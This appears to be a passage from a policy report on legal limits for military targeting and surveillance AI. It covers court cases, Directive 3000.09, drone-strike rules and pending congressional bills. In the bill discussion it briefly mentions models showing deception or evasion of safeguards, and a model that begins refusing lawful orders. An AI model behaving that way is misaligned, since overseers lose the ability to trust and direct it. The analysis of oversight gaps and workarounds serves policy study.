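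The courts have not yet settled whether the new laws are good enough. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, published by the civil liberties group behind the 2023 case, lists the later Palantir cases:

| State | Complaint | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | October 2022 | The state rewrote its law in late 2025, and the constitutional court declined to hear the case in February 2026. The police may still use Gotham |
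| Hesse, amended law | June 2024 | Pending |
| Bavaria | July 2025 | Pending |

GFF also says that Bavaria's police used their Palantir platform for at least a year without any legal basis. The federal government wants to give similar powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026) objects in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills do not stop officers from searching everyone's data to find a few suspects, and leave open how people can challenge the results.

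In *La Quadrature du Net*, the CJEU also held that a state may not make telecoms companies keep everyone's traffic and location data as a routine precaution. It made an exception for a serious threat to national security. France, which required companies to keep such data for a year, resisted more directly. Its government asked the country's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to disregard the ruling, arguing that the CJEU had exceeded its powers.

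The Conseil d'État refused in April 2021, but it found that the terrorist threat justified keeping everyone's data for the time being, as long as the government regularly reviewed the threat. It also let criminal investigators obtain the stored data through targeted preservation orders. The CJEU rejected this practice the following year in an Irish murder case, holding that investigators may not use data that companies keep for national security, even to solve serious crimes.

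The French government has a fair defence, because the country had suffered repeated attacks and the CJEU had allowed extensions if a threat persisted. But an emergency exception became an order that the prime minister renewed every year by decree. Parliament made the black boxes permanent in July 2021 and extended them to web addresses. The same law gave the services' independent overseer more power. If it objects to a surveillance measure, the services normally have to wait for the Conseil d'État to rule.

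After Belgium's constitutional court annulled the general retention of data in 2021, parliament passed a law that requires retention in certain places, including districts with enough serious crime. The CJEU allows retention targeted by area, but critics said the crime threshold was so low that the law would cover most of the country.

The CJEU has also loosened its limits. In 2020 it allowed states to require storage of everyone's internet addresses only to fight serious crime, prevent serious threats to public security or protect national security. In April 2024, in another case that La Quadrature du Net brought against France, it allowed such storage to pursue ordinary offences as well, such as online copyright infringement, if companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data. It is hard to tell whether the judges were responding to years of government pressure or considered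 this intrusion less serious.

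## Why limits on targeting work differently

European judges could restrict surveillance because someone outside the agency can refuse a search in advance or order officials to delete the data later. Both checks are much harder to apply to targeting, because armies do not ask a judge to approve each strike in a war and no court can undo a strike afterward.

Targeting is an easier case than surveillance in two respects. Surveillance law mostly governs how an agency obtains data, so an "any lawful use" clause permits much analysis that no law addresses, but the law of war applies to every attack, whatever software the attacker used to plan it. Strikes are also harder to hide than searches. SHAMROCK stayed secret for 30 years, whereas the American strike on an Iranian girls' school became public early in the war, though outsiders couldn't tell what part AI had played in it.

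Other conclusions about surveillance also apply to targeting. A president or defense secretary can drop a limit on targeting as quickly as one on surveillance, and officials can interpret vague wording loosely when no outsider reviews their interpretation.

### From detection to strike

American forces divide an attack into six steps, which can take weeks for a building on a list of planned targets and minutes for a missile launcher that is about to move.

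| Step | What people do | What a language model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice a possible target in images, signals or reports | Search and summarise intercepts and reports |
| Fix | Establish what it is and where | Link reports about the same person, vehicle or place |
| Track | Keep watching it | Little; sensors and image software do most of this |
| Target | Check its legal status, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon, approve or refuse | Draft the target file, rank targets, suggest weapons |
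| Engage | Attack | Pass on orders; in principle, direct drones |
| Assess | Find out what the attack did | Summarise the results and propose another strike |

A mistake in an early step can carry through all the later ones. If a model merges two reports and wrongly places a militia office in a clinic, the officer who reads the finished file sees an address with a military label. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Iranian school had such a label, reportedly because of outdated data. A model that summarised those records accurately would have repeated the error.

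### An officer who approves targets in seconds

The Pentagon's definitions come from its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and rank possible targets and steer itself, as long as a person makes the selection. Decision-support software advises people without controlling a weapon, and the use of language models in Maven seems to fit this category.

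Even with weapons, it can become unclear during an attack who is selecting the targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt them one by one, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets.

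Decision support can raise the same doubt without an autonomous weapon. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each man in Gaza whom a system called Lavender marked as a militant. According to their sources, the officers mostly checked that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

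Suppose an American officer approves a model's list of 1,000 targets, spending 20 seconds on each. Under the directive's definitions, the officer has selected every target, so the missiles are at most semi-autonomous. But 20 seconds is only long enough to catch an obvious mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a person needs four things to stop a system. This officer has the authority but not the time, and has little information beyond what the model wrote.

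An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target finishes the list in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the work takes 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 officers. Approving buildings and other fixed targets in seconds therefore mainly saves staff. The military has a much better argument for speed when a launcher is about to fire.

A commander could test whether officers really check targets before approving them by adding known false targets to the lists during exercises and counting how many the officers reject. Training matters as well as time. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system had worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

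### What the law of war already requires

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains three rules for attacks. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the core of these rules as binding custom:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, and at civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: attackers must call off an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively compared with the direct military advantage.
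- Precaution: attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target and to reduce civilian harm.

None of the rules requires a person to approve each strike. Distinction is partly a question of fact, and a model may become better at it than a tired soldier. Proportionality is harder to delegate to software. Software can estimate how many people are inside a building, but the law gives no formula for weighing their lives against the destruction of a command post, and someone has to answer for that judgment. Precaution can even favour AI, because if a commander has a tool that reliably checks targets against maps of hospitals, using it may be one of the feasible steps the rule requires.

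An "any lawful use" clause therefore rules out more in targeting than in surveillance, but enforcement is weak. Prosecutors usually have to prove that an officer intended to attack civilians or at least knew of the danger, so an officer who honestly trusted a faulty target file has probably made a mistake rather than committed a crime. Human analysts cause such mistakes too, but a model can repeat one across hundreds of targets before anyone investigates.

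The protocol also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States does this under its own policy, and the Department of Defense requires a legal review whenever it buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Such a review suits a missile better than a model that the supplier replaces every few months. Software that only recommends targets may not get a review, because lawyers may not regard it as a weapon.

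### What Directive 3000.09 adds

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as Lawfare points out, doesn't ban any type of weapon. It mainly determines which weapons need extra review.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though a defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under it, a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted of the earlier version that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text doesn't use it either. The department may well keep a human in the loop anyway, but it could stop doing so without changing the directive.

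The directive is deliberately vague about how much human judgment it requires. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. This is sensible for a ship's gun that has seconds to hit an incoming missile. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides, which leaves the department to judge its own conduct.

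Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before deployment. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is one of the three officials who approve development.

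Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The waiver does not cover the sentence on human judgment or the separate duty to conduct a legal review.

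The directive covers only weapon systems, which is its most important gap for language models. A model that proposes 1,000 targets can fall outside it, even though a drone that picks one is covered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to any software agent that can select and engage targets. That would still not cover a model whose target lists an officer approves in seconds. A House subcommittee goes further and wants rules for systems that help with planning, target development or recommendations to attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

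A general-purpose model in a weapon fits the directive badly. The department's ethical principles, which the directive applies to AI in weapons, call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. A tester could certify a language model for a narrow task such as recognising radar reports, but could hardly certify it for everything an operator might ask it to do.

### Whether the Pentagon revised it in 2026

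In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that Hegseth's January memorandum had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. This seems to be wrong. The memorandum let a board waive the department's own rules, but it did not repeal the directive that contains the requirement, and the Pentagon still relied on that directive in June.

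The White House ordered an update on June 5, giving Hegseth 90 days to complete it and requiring annual reviews after that. A week later, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would manage the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, and the deadline passed on September 3. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

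Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) warned the armed services committees that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. A 2023 statute requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing it, which is useful but doesn't stop the change from taking effect.

Hegseth's rules on weapons against drones show how quickly such rules usually change. He issued them in late September 2026 and replaced them on November 5 with a memo that needed only his signature. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the new memo sends completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of the task force in charge instead of a deputy general counsel. It also makes officials record any delay or refusal of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth had a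 good reason to hurry because unidentified drones were flying over American bases, but the memo also gives cautious officers a reason to approve requests quickly.

### Why judges rarely rule on strikes

In August 2012, an American drone strike in Yemen killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a police officer. Their family asked American judges to declare the strike unlawful. In *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case under the political question doctrine, which leaves certain decisions to the elected branches. The judges held that they could not rule on the strike without second-guessing the decision to launch it. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the court's opinion, called congressional oversight of drone strikes "a joke" in a separate opinion.

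American judges are more willing to interpret a statute than to assess whether a strike was wise. If Congress required a named officer to approve every target, a court could ask whether that officer had done so. A victim's family might still have no right to sue, and the government could try to keep the evidence secret.

Other relatives of the two men sued in Germany, because the United States relays drone signals through its air base at Ramstein. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but only if there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law and German state authority has a sufficient connection to that danger. The court saw no such danger, because it considered the American view of who is a lawful target defensible, so it did not require Germany to act against the use of the base for strikes.

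The European Court of Human Rights has another difficulty, because the Convention protects people only within a state's jurisdiction. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized, and the bombs killed many civilians. The father of two boys who died complained about Germany's investigation rather than the strike. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the Court found that Germany had jurisdiction for the purpose of investigating, partly because only Germany could prosecute its soldiers serving there, but it held that the investigation had been good enough. The Court went further in July 2025, when it held that Russia's planned attacks across Ukraine came within Russian jurisdiction, but Russia had already left the Convention system and ignored the ruling.

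Independent approval in advance and court review afterwards, the protections that worked best against surveillance, are therefore largely missing for targeting. Limits have to either take effect earlier, when the military designs, tests and buys a system, or depend on military investigators and Congress after an attack.

### How long the drone rules lasted

Since 2013, successive presidents have set rules for counterterrorism strikes outside recognised war zones. With these rules the executive limited its own targeting, and their history is long enough to test how durable they are.

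| President | Main rule | In force | When the public could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Targets must pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans; near certainty that no civilian will die | May 2013 to October 2017 | August 2016, with deletions, after the ACLU sued |
| Trump | No imminent threat needed; commanders decide within plans for each country | October 2017 to January 2021 | May 2021, with deletions |
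| Biden | White House approval; stricter standards again from October 2022 | January 2021 to early 2025 | 2023, with deletions |
| Trump | Commanders regain wider authority | Since early 2025 | Not published |

Every new president changed the rules within nine months of taking office. Exceptions could also weaken a rule still in force. Trump's first set of rules formally kept the near certainty standard, but The New York Times reported that some country plans applied a lower standard to adult men.

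Commanders fairly complained that Obama's targeting rules could let a known militant escape while officials in Washington discussed the case. But it is concerning that each president could so easily settle that argument alone. Biden's surveillance order had American exporters to defend it, but villagers in Yemen and Somalia have no such leverage over targeting rules. The public usually saw those rules only years after they took effect.

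### Whether models are too unreliable to attack alone

Amodei argued in February 2026 that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Both sides of this debate are more confident than the public evidence justifies.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one Army corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30% in snow. But those tests measured image recognition, not a language model's performance, and they are too old to be good evidence about current systems. Wargame experiments from the same year found that language models sometimes escalated conflicts unpredictably. Those models are also obsolete, and deciding whether to escalate is a different task from identifying a tank.

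The better argument is that tests rarely reproduce wartime conditions. An enemy will use decoys, jam signals and plant false messages for a model to read, and will look for whatever the testers missed. Rare errors also add up. At the scale of the Iran war, with more than 13,000 targets, an error rate of 1% would mean about 130 wrong targets, and 0.1% would mean about 13. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error, and many more if one trial failed.

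People make such errors too. In August 2021 an American drone crew and its commanders, working without a language model, mistook an aid worker in Kabul for a terrorist and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Models should be compared with trained people doing the same task under the same pressure, but the Pentagon has published no such comparison for current models and may not be able to make a good one. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), government auditors found that the department counted completed tasks in its responsible AI plan but did not measure whether the plan was working. In February, only three of the ten posts in the office responsible for the plan were filled.

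The claim should lapse task by task. According to Just Security, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radars on its own since the early 1990s. A radar gives off a recognisable signal, and few civilians own one. Picking out a fighter among farmers is much harder, because the difference may depend on what a person intends to do. For each task, the limit should end when realistic trials, including attempts to deceive the system, show that it makes serious errors no more often than trained people do. The limit should return when the supplier changes the model substantially. The directive already requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. That requirement will be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's aim of adopting new models within 30 days.

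The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is best placed to certify this. Congress created it in 1983 to test weapons independently of the people who buy them, and it reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. It has access to classified trials that no AI company could see. Developers should have to give it their own records of how the model fails, and outside experts with clearances should check the office's methods. But Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. A White House memorandum orders standard methods for testing national security AI and calls for them to be sent to presidential advisers, but it doesn't mention giving them to Congress.

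### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013, under a treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers, but they have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. An expert group has met on the subject since 2016 and was still discussing draft text in 2025, according to Just Security. On November 21, 2026, the governments decided to begin drafting international rules. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

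The talks proceed by consensus, so any participating government can block an agreement. Any treaty they produce will bind the United States only if the president ratifies it with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. It would then be far more durable than Directive 3000.09, although a president might still claim the power to withdraw alone. The treaty's reach will depend on how it defines the weapons it covers. A ban on weapons that choose targets without a person would not affect the officer with the list of 1,000, unless the drafters also specify how much time and information that person must have.

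## Statutory limits on military and surveillance AI

Any treaty on autonomous weapons is years away, but Congress could limit the Pentagon's use of AI with a single statute. Senator Elissa Slotkin (D-Michigan) introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2, 2026. Both bills cover surveillance as well as weapons. Their ideas are more likely to become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy, because Congress has passed one every year since 1961.

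### The case for a statute

The argument for leaving these limits to Congress runs as follows:

1. Congress debates in public, so people can object to a rule before it takes effect.
2. A statute sets a general rule, whichever company's model an agency uses.
3. It binds companies and the executive alike.
4. Only another public vote can change it.
5. So Congress should set the limits that matter most.

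The debate is less open than this suggests. Senior members of the armed services committees negotiate the final defence bill in private. Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson removed a clause on fertility treatment for military families in 2025, after both chambers had passed it and the negotiators had kept it. A surveillance clause could disappear the same way. But anyone could compare the versions of the bill and ask who had removed it, which outsiders can't do with a secret contract.

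Classified annexes are a bigger problem. Gillibrand's bill would let Congress approve a particular autonomous weapon by joint resolution after the defense secretary explained in a classified annex why the military needed it. One clause requires the resolution to name the weapon and its mission, but another prescribes the resolution's wording and leaves a blank only for the date of the request. If Congress used that wording, voters could not tell which weapon it had approved.

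General rules also require some understanding of what they regulate. In last year's defence act, Congress told the Pentagon to grade its AI models by "ultimate use case-based risk" but did not define the phrase. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) also criticises the act's definition of a major AI system, which covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. A small team may well be using the most powerful systems. But Congress doesn't need to know how a model works to ban the Army from building files on protesters. It needs much more technical advice to set rules for weapons, where the acceptable error rate depends on the task.

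A statute binds every agency only if Congress writes it that way. The AI clauses in this year's bills apply to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA but not the FBI or the immigration agency. A president can also violate a statute, as George W. Bush did with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or use a waiver so often that it becomes normal practice.

Congress is also slow. Under last year's act, the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish its framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers will have released many new models by then. The annual bill partly makes up for this by letting Congress return to a subject every year. For fiscal 2024, Congress required a briefing on any change to Directive 3000.09. The next year it added annual reports on autonomous weapons, and the year after that it required written notice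 of each waiver within 30 days. These provisions only require the Pentagon to report and don't limit what it may build.

Party control is a harder objection to answer, because members of the president's party may not want to restrict him, and the opposition may block a good clause because it dislikes the rest of the bill. In July, Senate Democrats blocked a defence bill because they objected to the war with Iran, even though the bill contained AI limits that two of their own senior members had drafted. The AI limits were less partisan. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee had accepted them into its draft. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public quarrels between Congress and the Pentagon over the war and the firing of military leaders, which may partly explain why Republicans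 agreed.

### What the texts would forbid

The House column in the table describes the committee's draft, which members could still amend before the House passed the bill.

| | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Defence bill, Senate committee | Defence bill, House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden surveillance | Using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis" | Using AI on information about U.S. persons in the country for any of six purposes, including tracking, scoring and building files | Using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, in less specific terms | No ban reported |
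| Weapons rule | No lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision | No autonomous weapons outside four listed exceptions | Appropriate human judgment, with means of supervision, shutdown and record-keeping | A new Pentagon policy within a year that keeps human commanders responsible |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI launch | No AI launch or choice of targets | No AI decision to launch | No ban reported |
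| Waiver | For weapons, a year at a time; none for surveillance | None, but Congress may approve other weapons for three years | Unclear whether the directive's waiver remains | None reported |
| Reporting | To Congress within 5 days of a weapons waiver; nothing on surveillance | To Congress 15 days before the first use of each high-consequence category, and 30 days before fielding an excepted weapon | Privacy impact assessments and a repository of incidents | None reported |
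| Remedy for victims | None | None | None reported | None reported |

Slotkin's surveillance clause protects "individuals or groups in the United States", so it is the first American limit discussed here that clearly covers the foreign student in Chicago. It also applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which rules out the defence that anyone could have bought the data. According to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary of the bill, the clause reinforces existing protections. It does more than that, because no existing statute clearly stops the Pentagon from analysing bought records.

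Gillibrand's clause is more precise because it names the operations an analyst would ask a model to perform, such as matching one person across several datasets, mapping someone's contacts or assigning a threat score. A government lawyer would find these harder to reinterpret than "profiling". But the clause protects only U.S. persons, so it doesn't cover the student either.

The clause is also unclear about how many of its six forbidden purposes an exception covers. The last purpose is selecting someone for investigation, "unless such activity is expressly authorized by Federal law" and has a documented basis. If that exception covers only the last purpose, the NSA could not use a model to map the contacts of an American spy, even with a court order, unless there was a specific threat to the Pentagon's own people or operations. If it covers all six, the ban is much weaker. Congress should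 specify which purposes the exception covers.

The Senate committee's clause is closer to Slotkin's. It would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association judges it less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals, and vague wording in Section 215 gave government lawyers a lot of room for interpretation.

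Slotkin's bill would put the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law without defining it. A defense secretary could no longer delete the phrase but could still decide what it meant. The bill also ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the version of the directive dated January 25, 2023, so a looser revision would not change the rule for those uses.

The Senate committee's text is more specific about what the phrase requires. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets. These requirements could be hard for a drone to meet when the enemy jams its radio, which is when the military most wants it to act alone. The committee still endorsed lethal autonomous weapons in general and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it presumably did not mean to ban such drones.

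Gillibrand's bill would make autonomous weapons illegal unless they fell into one of four categories, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming objects. Congress would have to vote to allow any others, even a drone like Israel's Harpy, which hunts radars on its own but is one of the easier autonomous weapons to justify. The bill provides a fast procedure for these votes, with at most ten hours of Senate debate and no filibuster, and any approval would expire after three years. It therefore requires full legislative authorisation, whereas the other texts mostly forbid a few uses and don't restrict the rest.

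Her bill is also the only one of these texts known to cover a language model that merely recommends targets. It would treat target recommendation as "high-consequence", so an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it in writing before operational use. A named person would need enough information to understand the model's significant outputs, as far as technically feasible, and the practical ability to stop it. The bill doesn't require that this person have enough time to review each output, so an officer who approves 1,000 targets at 20 seconds each might still comply.

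Two narrower Senate bills deal mainly with weapons. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* supplied substantial parts of the committee's text. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements.

### Waivers and remedies

Slotkin's waiver applies only to weapons and is considerably tighter than the one in Directive 3000.09. The defense secretary must personally certify that extraordinary circumstances require it, and that the system is no more likely than trained people to act against the commander's intent. Congress must get the reasons and test results within five days, in unclassified form, though the secretary may put some of them in a classified annex.

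The waiver is weak because the secretary judges the test results, with no independent tester to confirm them, and may renew it every year without limit. It also fits badly with the reasons Slotkin's office gives for the bill. Her summary says some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", but a secretary could waive human judgment partly because the system had performed well in tests. Congress would have to decide whether the limit should depend on how reliable the systems are or be more permanent.

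Neither Slotkin's bill nor Gillibrand's gives victims a right to sue or sets a penalty for officials who break the rules. Congress can apply pressure itself, and it often withholds travel money to get an overdue report. The Senate committee's version of the defense bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has separate sections restricting travel money for the defense secretary's office and for the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. Such restrictions do nothing for a person on whom an agency has wrongly built a file.

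The Al-Haramain case failed because the 1978 Act did not clearly let victims sue the government. To provide a real remedy, a new statute would have to name the United States as a possible defendant, set a minimum payment and require officials to tell people about a violation once secrecy was no longer necessary. The government would object that lawsuits expose its methods. Judges can examine secret evidence in private, but the objection is serious, and some cases would probably fail because of it.

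### Where the defence bill stands

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9, according to its *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Most of the AI text came from a bill that Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons had introduced on June 8. The committee also adopted Senator Kelly's requirement of "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

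The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until the voter identification bill reached him.

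The House and Senate were far from agreeing on a text in the autumn. On October 15, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, were still comparing the House's version with the one the Senate committee had approved. In late November, supporters of Section 702 hoped to add its renewal to the bill, so the bill was evidently unfinished. No final text seems to have been public by early December.

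None of the AI limits is law yet. The Senate committee's weapons rules and short surveillance ban have advanced furthest. Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets did not make it into the committee's draft. Negotiators could also choose the House approach, which lets the Pentagon decide most of the content. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the House draft did not strengthen human control of autonomous weapons.

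If Congress does not finish by January 3, when its term ends, the defence bill and all the separate bills lapse. Democrats will then control both houses and could reintroduce the bills, but would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority to enact them.

### Profiling a city under Slotkin's bill

Suppose an Army intelligence unit buys a month of location data for every phone in Denver and wants a model to write a profile of each owner, including where they live, whom they meet and which meetings they attend.

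Slotkin's bill restricts only the use of AI, so it would not stop the unit from buying the data or storing it indefinitely. But the unit could not lawfully have the model write the profiles, because it could not give an individual legal basis for profiling each of the city's about 700,000 residents. Buying the data from a broker would not change this, and neither would the use of advertising IDs, since the model's task is to find out who owns each phone.

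The unit could try to get around this clause by first using an ordinary database search, which might not count as AI, to find the 300 phones that had been near an Army base at night. It could then argue that being near the base gave it an articulable reason to profile each of those people. It is unclear whether that would be a "legal basis", because the bill does not require suspicion of a crime or approval by a judge. The clause would stop the unit from profiling the whole city, but it might allow many smaller searches, each based on a weak reason.

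The unit could also ask an agency the bill does not cover, such as the FBI, to profile the city and give the Army a list of names. A tighter clause would forbid the Pentagon from requesting or receiving any product it could not lawfully make itself.

The greatest difficulty would be discovering violations. The unit would not have to log the model's searches, get anyone's approval in advance or report the searches to Congress. The bill would fail three of the European Court's eight criteria, those on authorisation, supervision and review. The public would probably learn of a violation from a leak, as it did with the phone records.

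Gillibrand's bill would cover the profiling more clearly, because it forbids mapping a person's routines or keeping a file on them. But it would leave the student's phone unprotected. The bill also bans analysing bought data "for the primary purpose of circumventing" other legal protections, but this ban adds little because the Army could almost always cite another purpose, such as protecting the base.

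### Cities that make the police ask first

Some American cities and counties require a vote before the police acquire surveillance technology. Santa Clara County in California passed such a law in June 2016, and the ACLU began promoting a model version that September. More than 20 cities and counties have since adopted one, including Oakland, Seattle and San Francisco. The police usually have to publish a proposed policy and an assessment of its effects, defend them at a public meeting, get the council's approval and report each year on how they used the technology. Some of these laws let residents sue.

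Nobody seems to have measured compliance across all these places, so the evidence comes from individual cities, and it is mixed. The laws have revealed a great deal about cameras, licence plate readers and drones, and councils have attached conditions to some of them. But police have found ways around the rules. In 2019 San Francisco banned its departments from using face recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had since asked outside agencies to run at least five such searches for them. The Army unit that asked the FBI for its Denver list would be using the same workaround.

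Laws that require only publication have achieved less. New York City's 2020 law requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance tool but not to get the council's approval. In 2022 the city's inspector general for the police found that many of the policies were too general for the public to learn much from them.

AI is easy to miss when a council reviews surveillance technology. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's law in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019) and found that city staff had not recognised that some of the tools on their own list relied on algorithms. A supplier can also use an ordinary software update to add a language model to a product the council approved years ago. To keep control, a council would have to require a new vote when a product's capabilities changed, as well as when the police bought something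 new.

These laws can also be a burden. San Diego's council had to extend its deadline for reviewing existing tools because the city had so many. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters let the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval. Police and their supporters had argued that the old process was too slow to deal with crime. Critics may regret the result, but voters decided it openly, which is how defenders of statutory limits think such limits should end.

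### Combining statutes, directives and company limits

Many objections to statutes come from expecting one statute to cover everything. A different design would set limits that protect rights in a statute, leave technical detail to directives, require suppliers to disclose how their models fail, and protect a company that declines to sell. Different people have proposed parts of this design, but neither Slotkin's bill nor Gillibrand's contains all of it.

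Slotkin's bill comes closest on rights limits, since its surveillance ban has no waiver and no expiry date. The government could reasonably worry that an attack inside the United States might require it to trace thousands of contacts overnight. Congress could allow for that by copying the emergency rule for foreign intelligence wiretaps, which lets surveillance start before a court approves it.

For weapons, Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress consider putting all or part of Directive 3000.09 into law while letting the Pentagon waive some of it. If the rules are detailed, they would have them expire after one or two years so that Congress had to revisit them. An expiry date suits a reliability limit, but it would be a mistake for the surveillance ban. Opponents could end a temporary ban by blocking its renewal, without winning a vote to repeal it, and Congress's failure to renew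 Section 702 shows how easily that can happen.

Gillibrand's bill would require suppliers to report within 72 hours if someone had stolen or tampered with their model. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or newly discovered behaviour such as deception or evasion of safeguards. The Pentagon would then have another seven days to notify the armed services committees. Congress would learn some of what the developer knows, but the developer would not gain a veto.

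A reporting requirement would still depend on the company's honesty, which is Heidy Khlaaf's objection to letting AI companies report on their own products. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that reports that its model has begun refusing lawful orders would also give the Pentagon evidence for designating it a supply chain risk. Congress could forbid the Pentagon to exclude a company because of a prompt and honest report, and have the Pentagon's independent testing office check what companies disclose.

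A protected right to refuse a sale has less support in the current bills, and neither Slotkin's nor Gillibrand's includes one. Congress could give suppliers something similar by adding one sentence to the 2018 Act that adopts Judge Henderson's narrower reading. Federal law already protects some refusals on principle. Since 1973, it has protected hospitals and doctors who receive certain federal funds from having to perform abortions against their beliefs.

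The precedent also shows a problem with such a right. A refusal harms patients much more in a county with one hospital than in a city with ten. The government would argue that an AI supplier's refusal would likewise do serious harm if a military operation depended on the supplier. It could add that a company might sign a contract, wait until the Pentagon relied on its model and then threaten to leave unless it got new conditions. The right would therefore have to be limited to refusing new sales or new uses, not abandoning work in progress, and a departing supplier would have to give the Pentagon enough time to switch.

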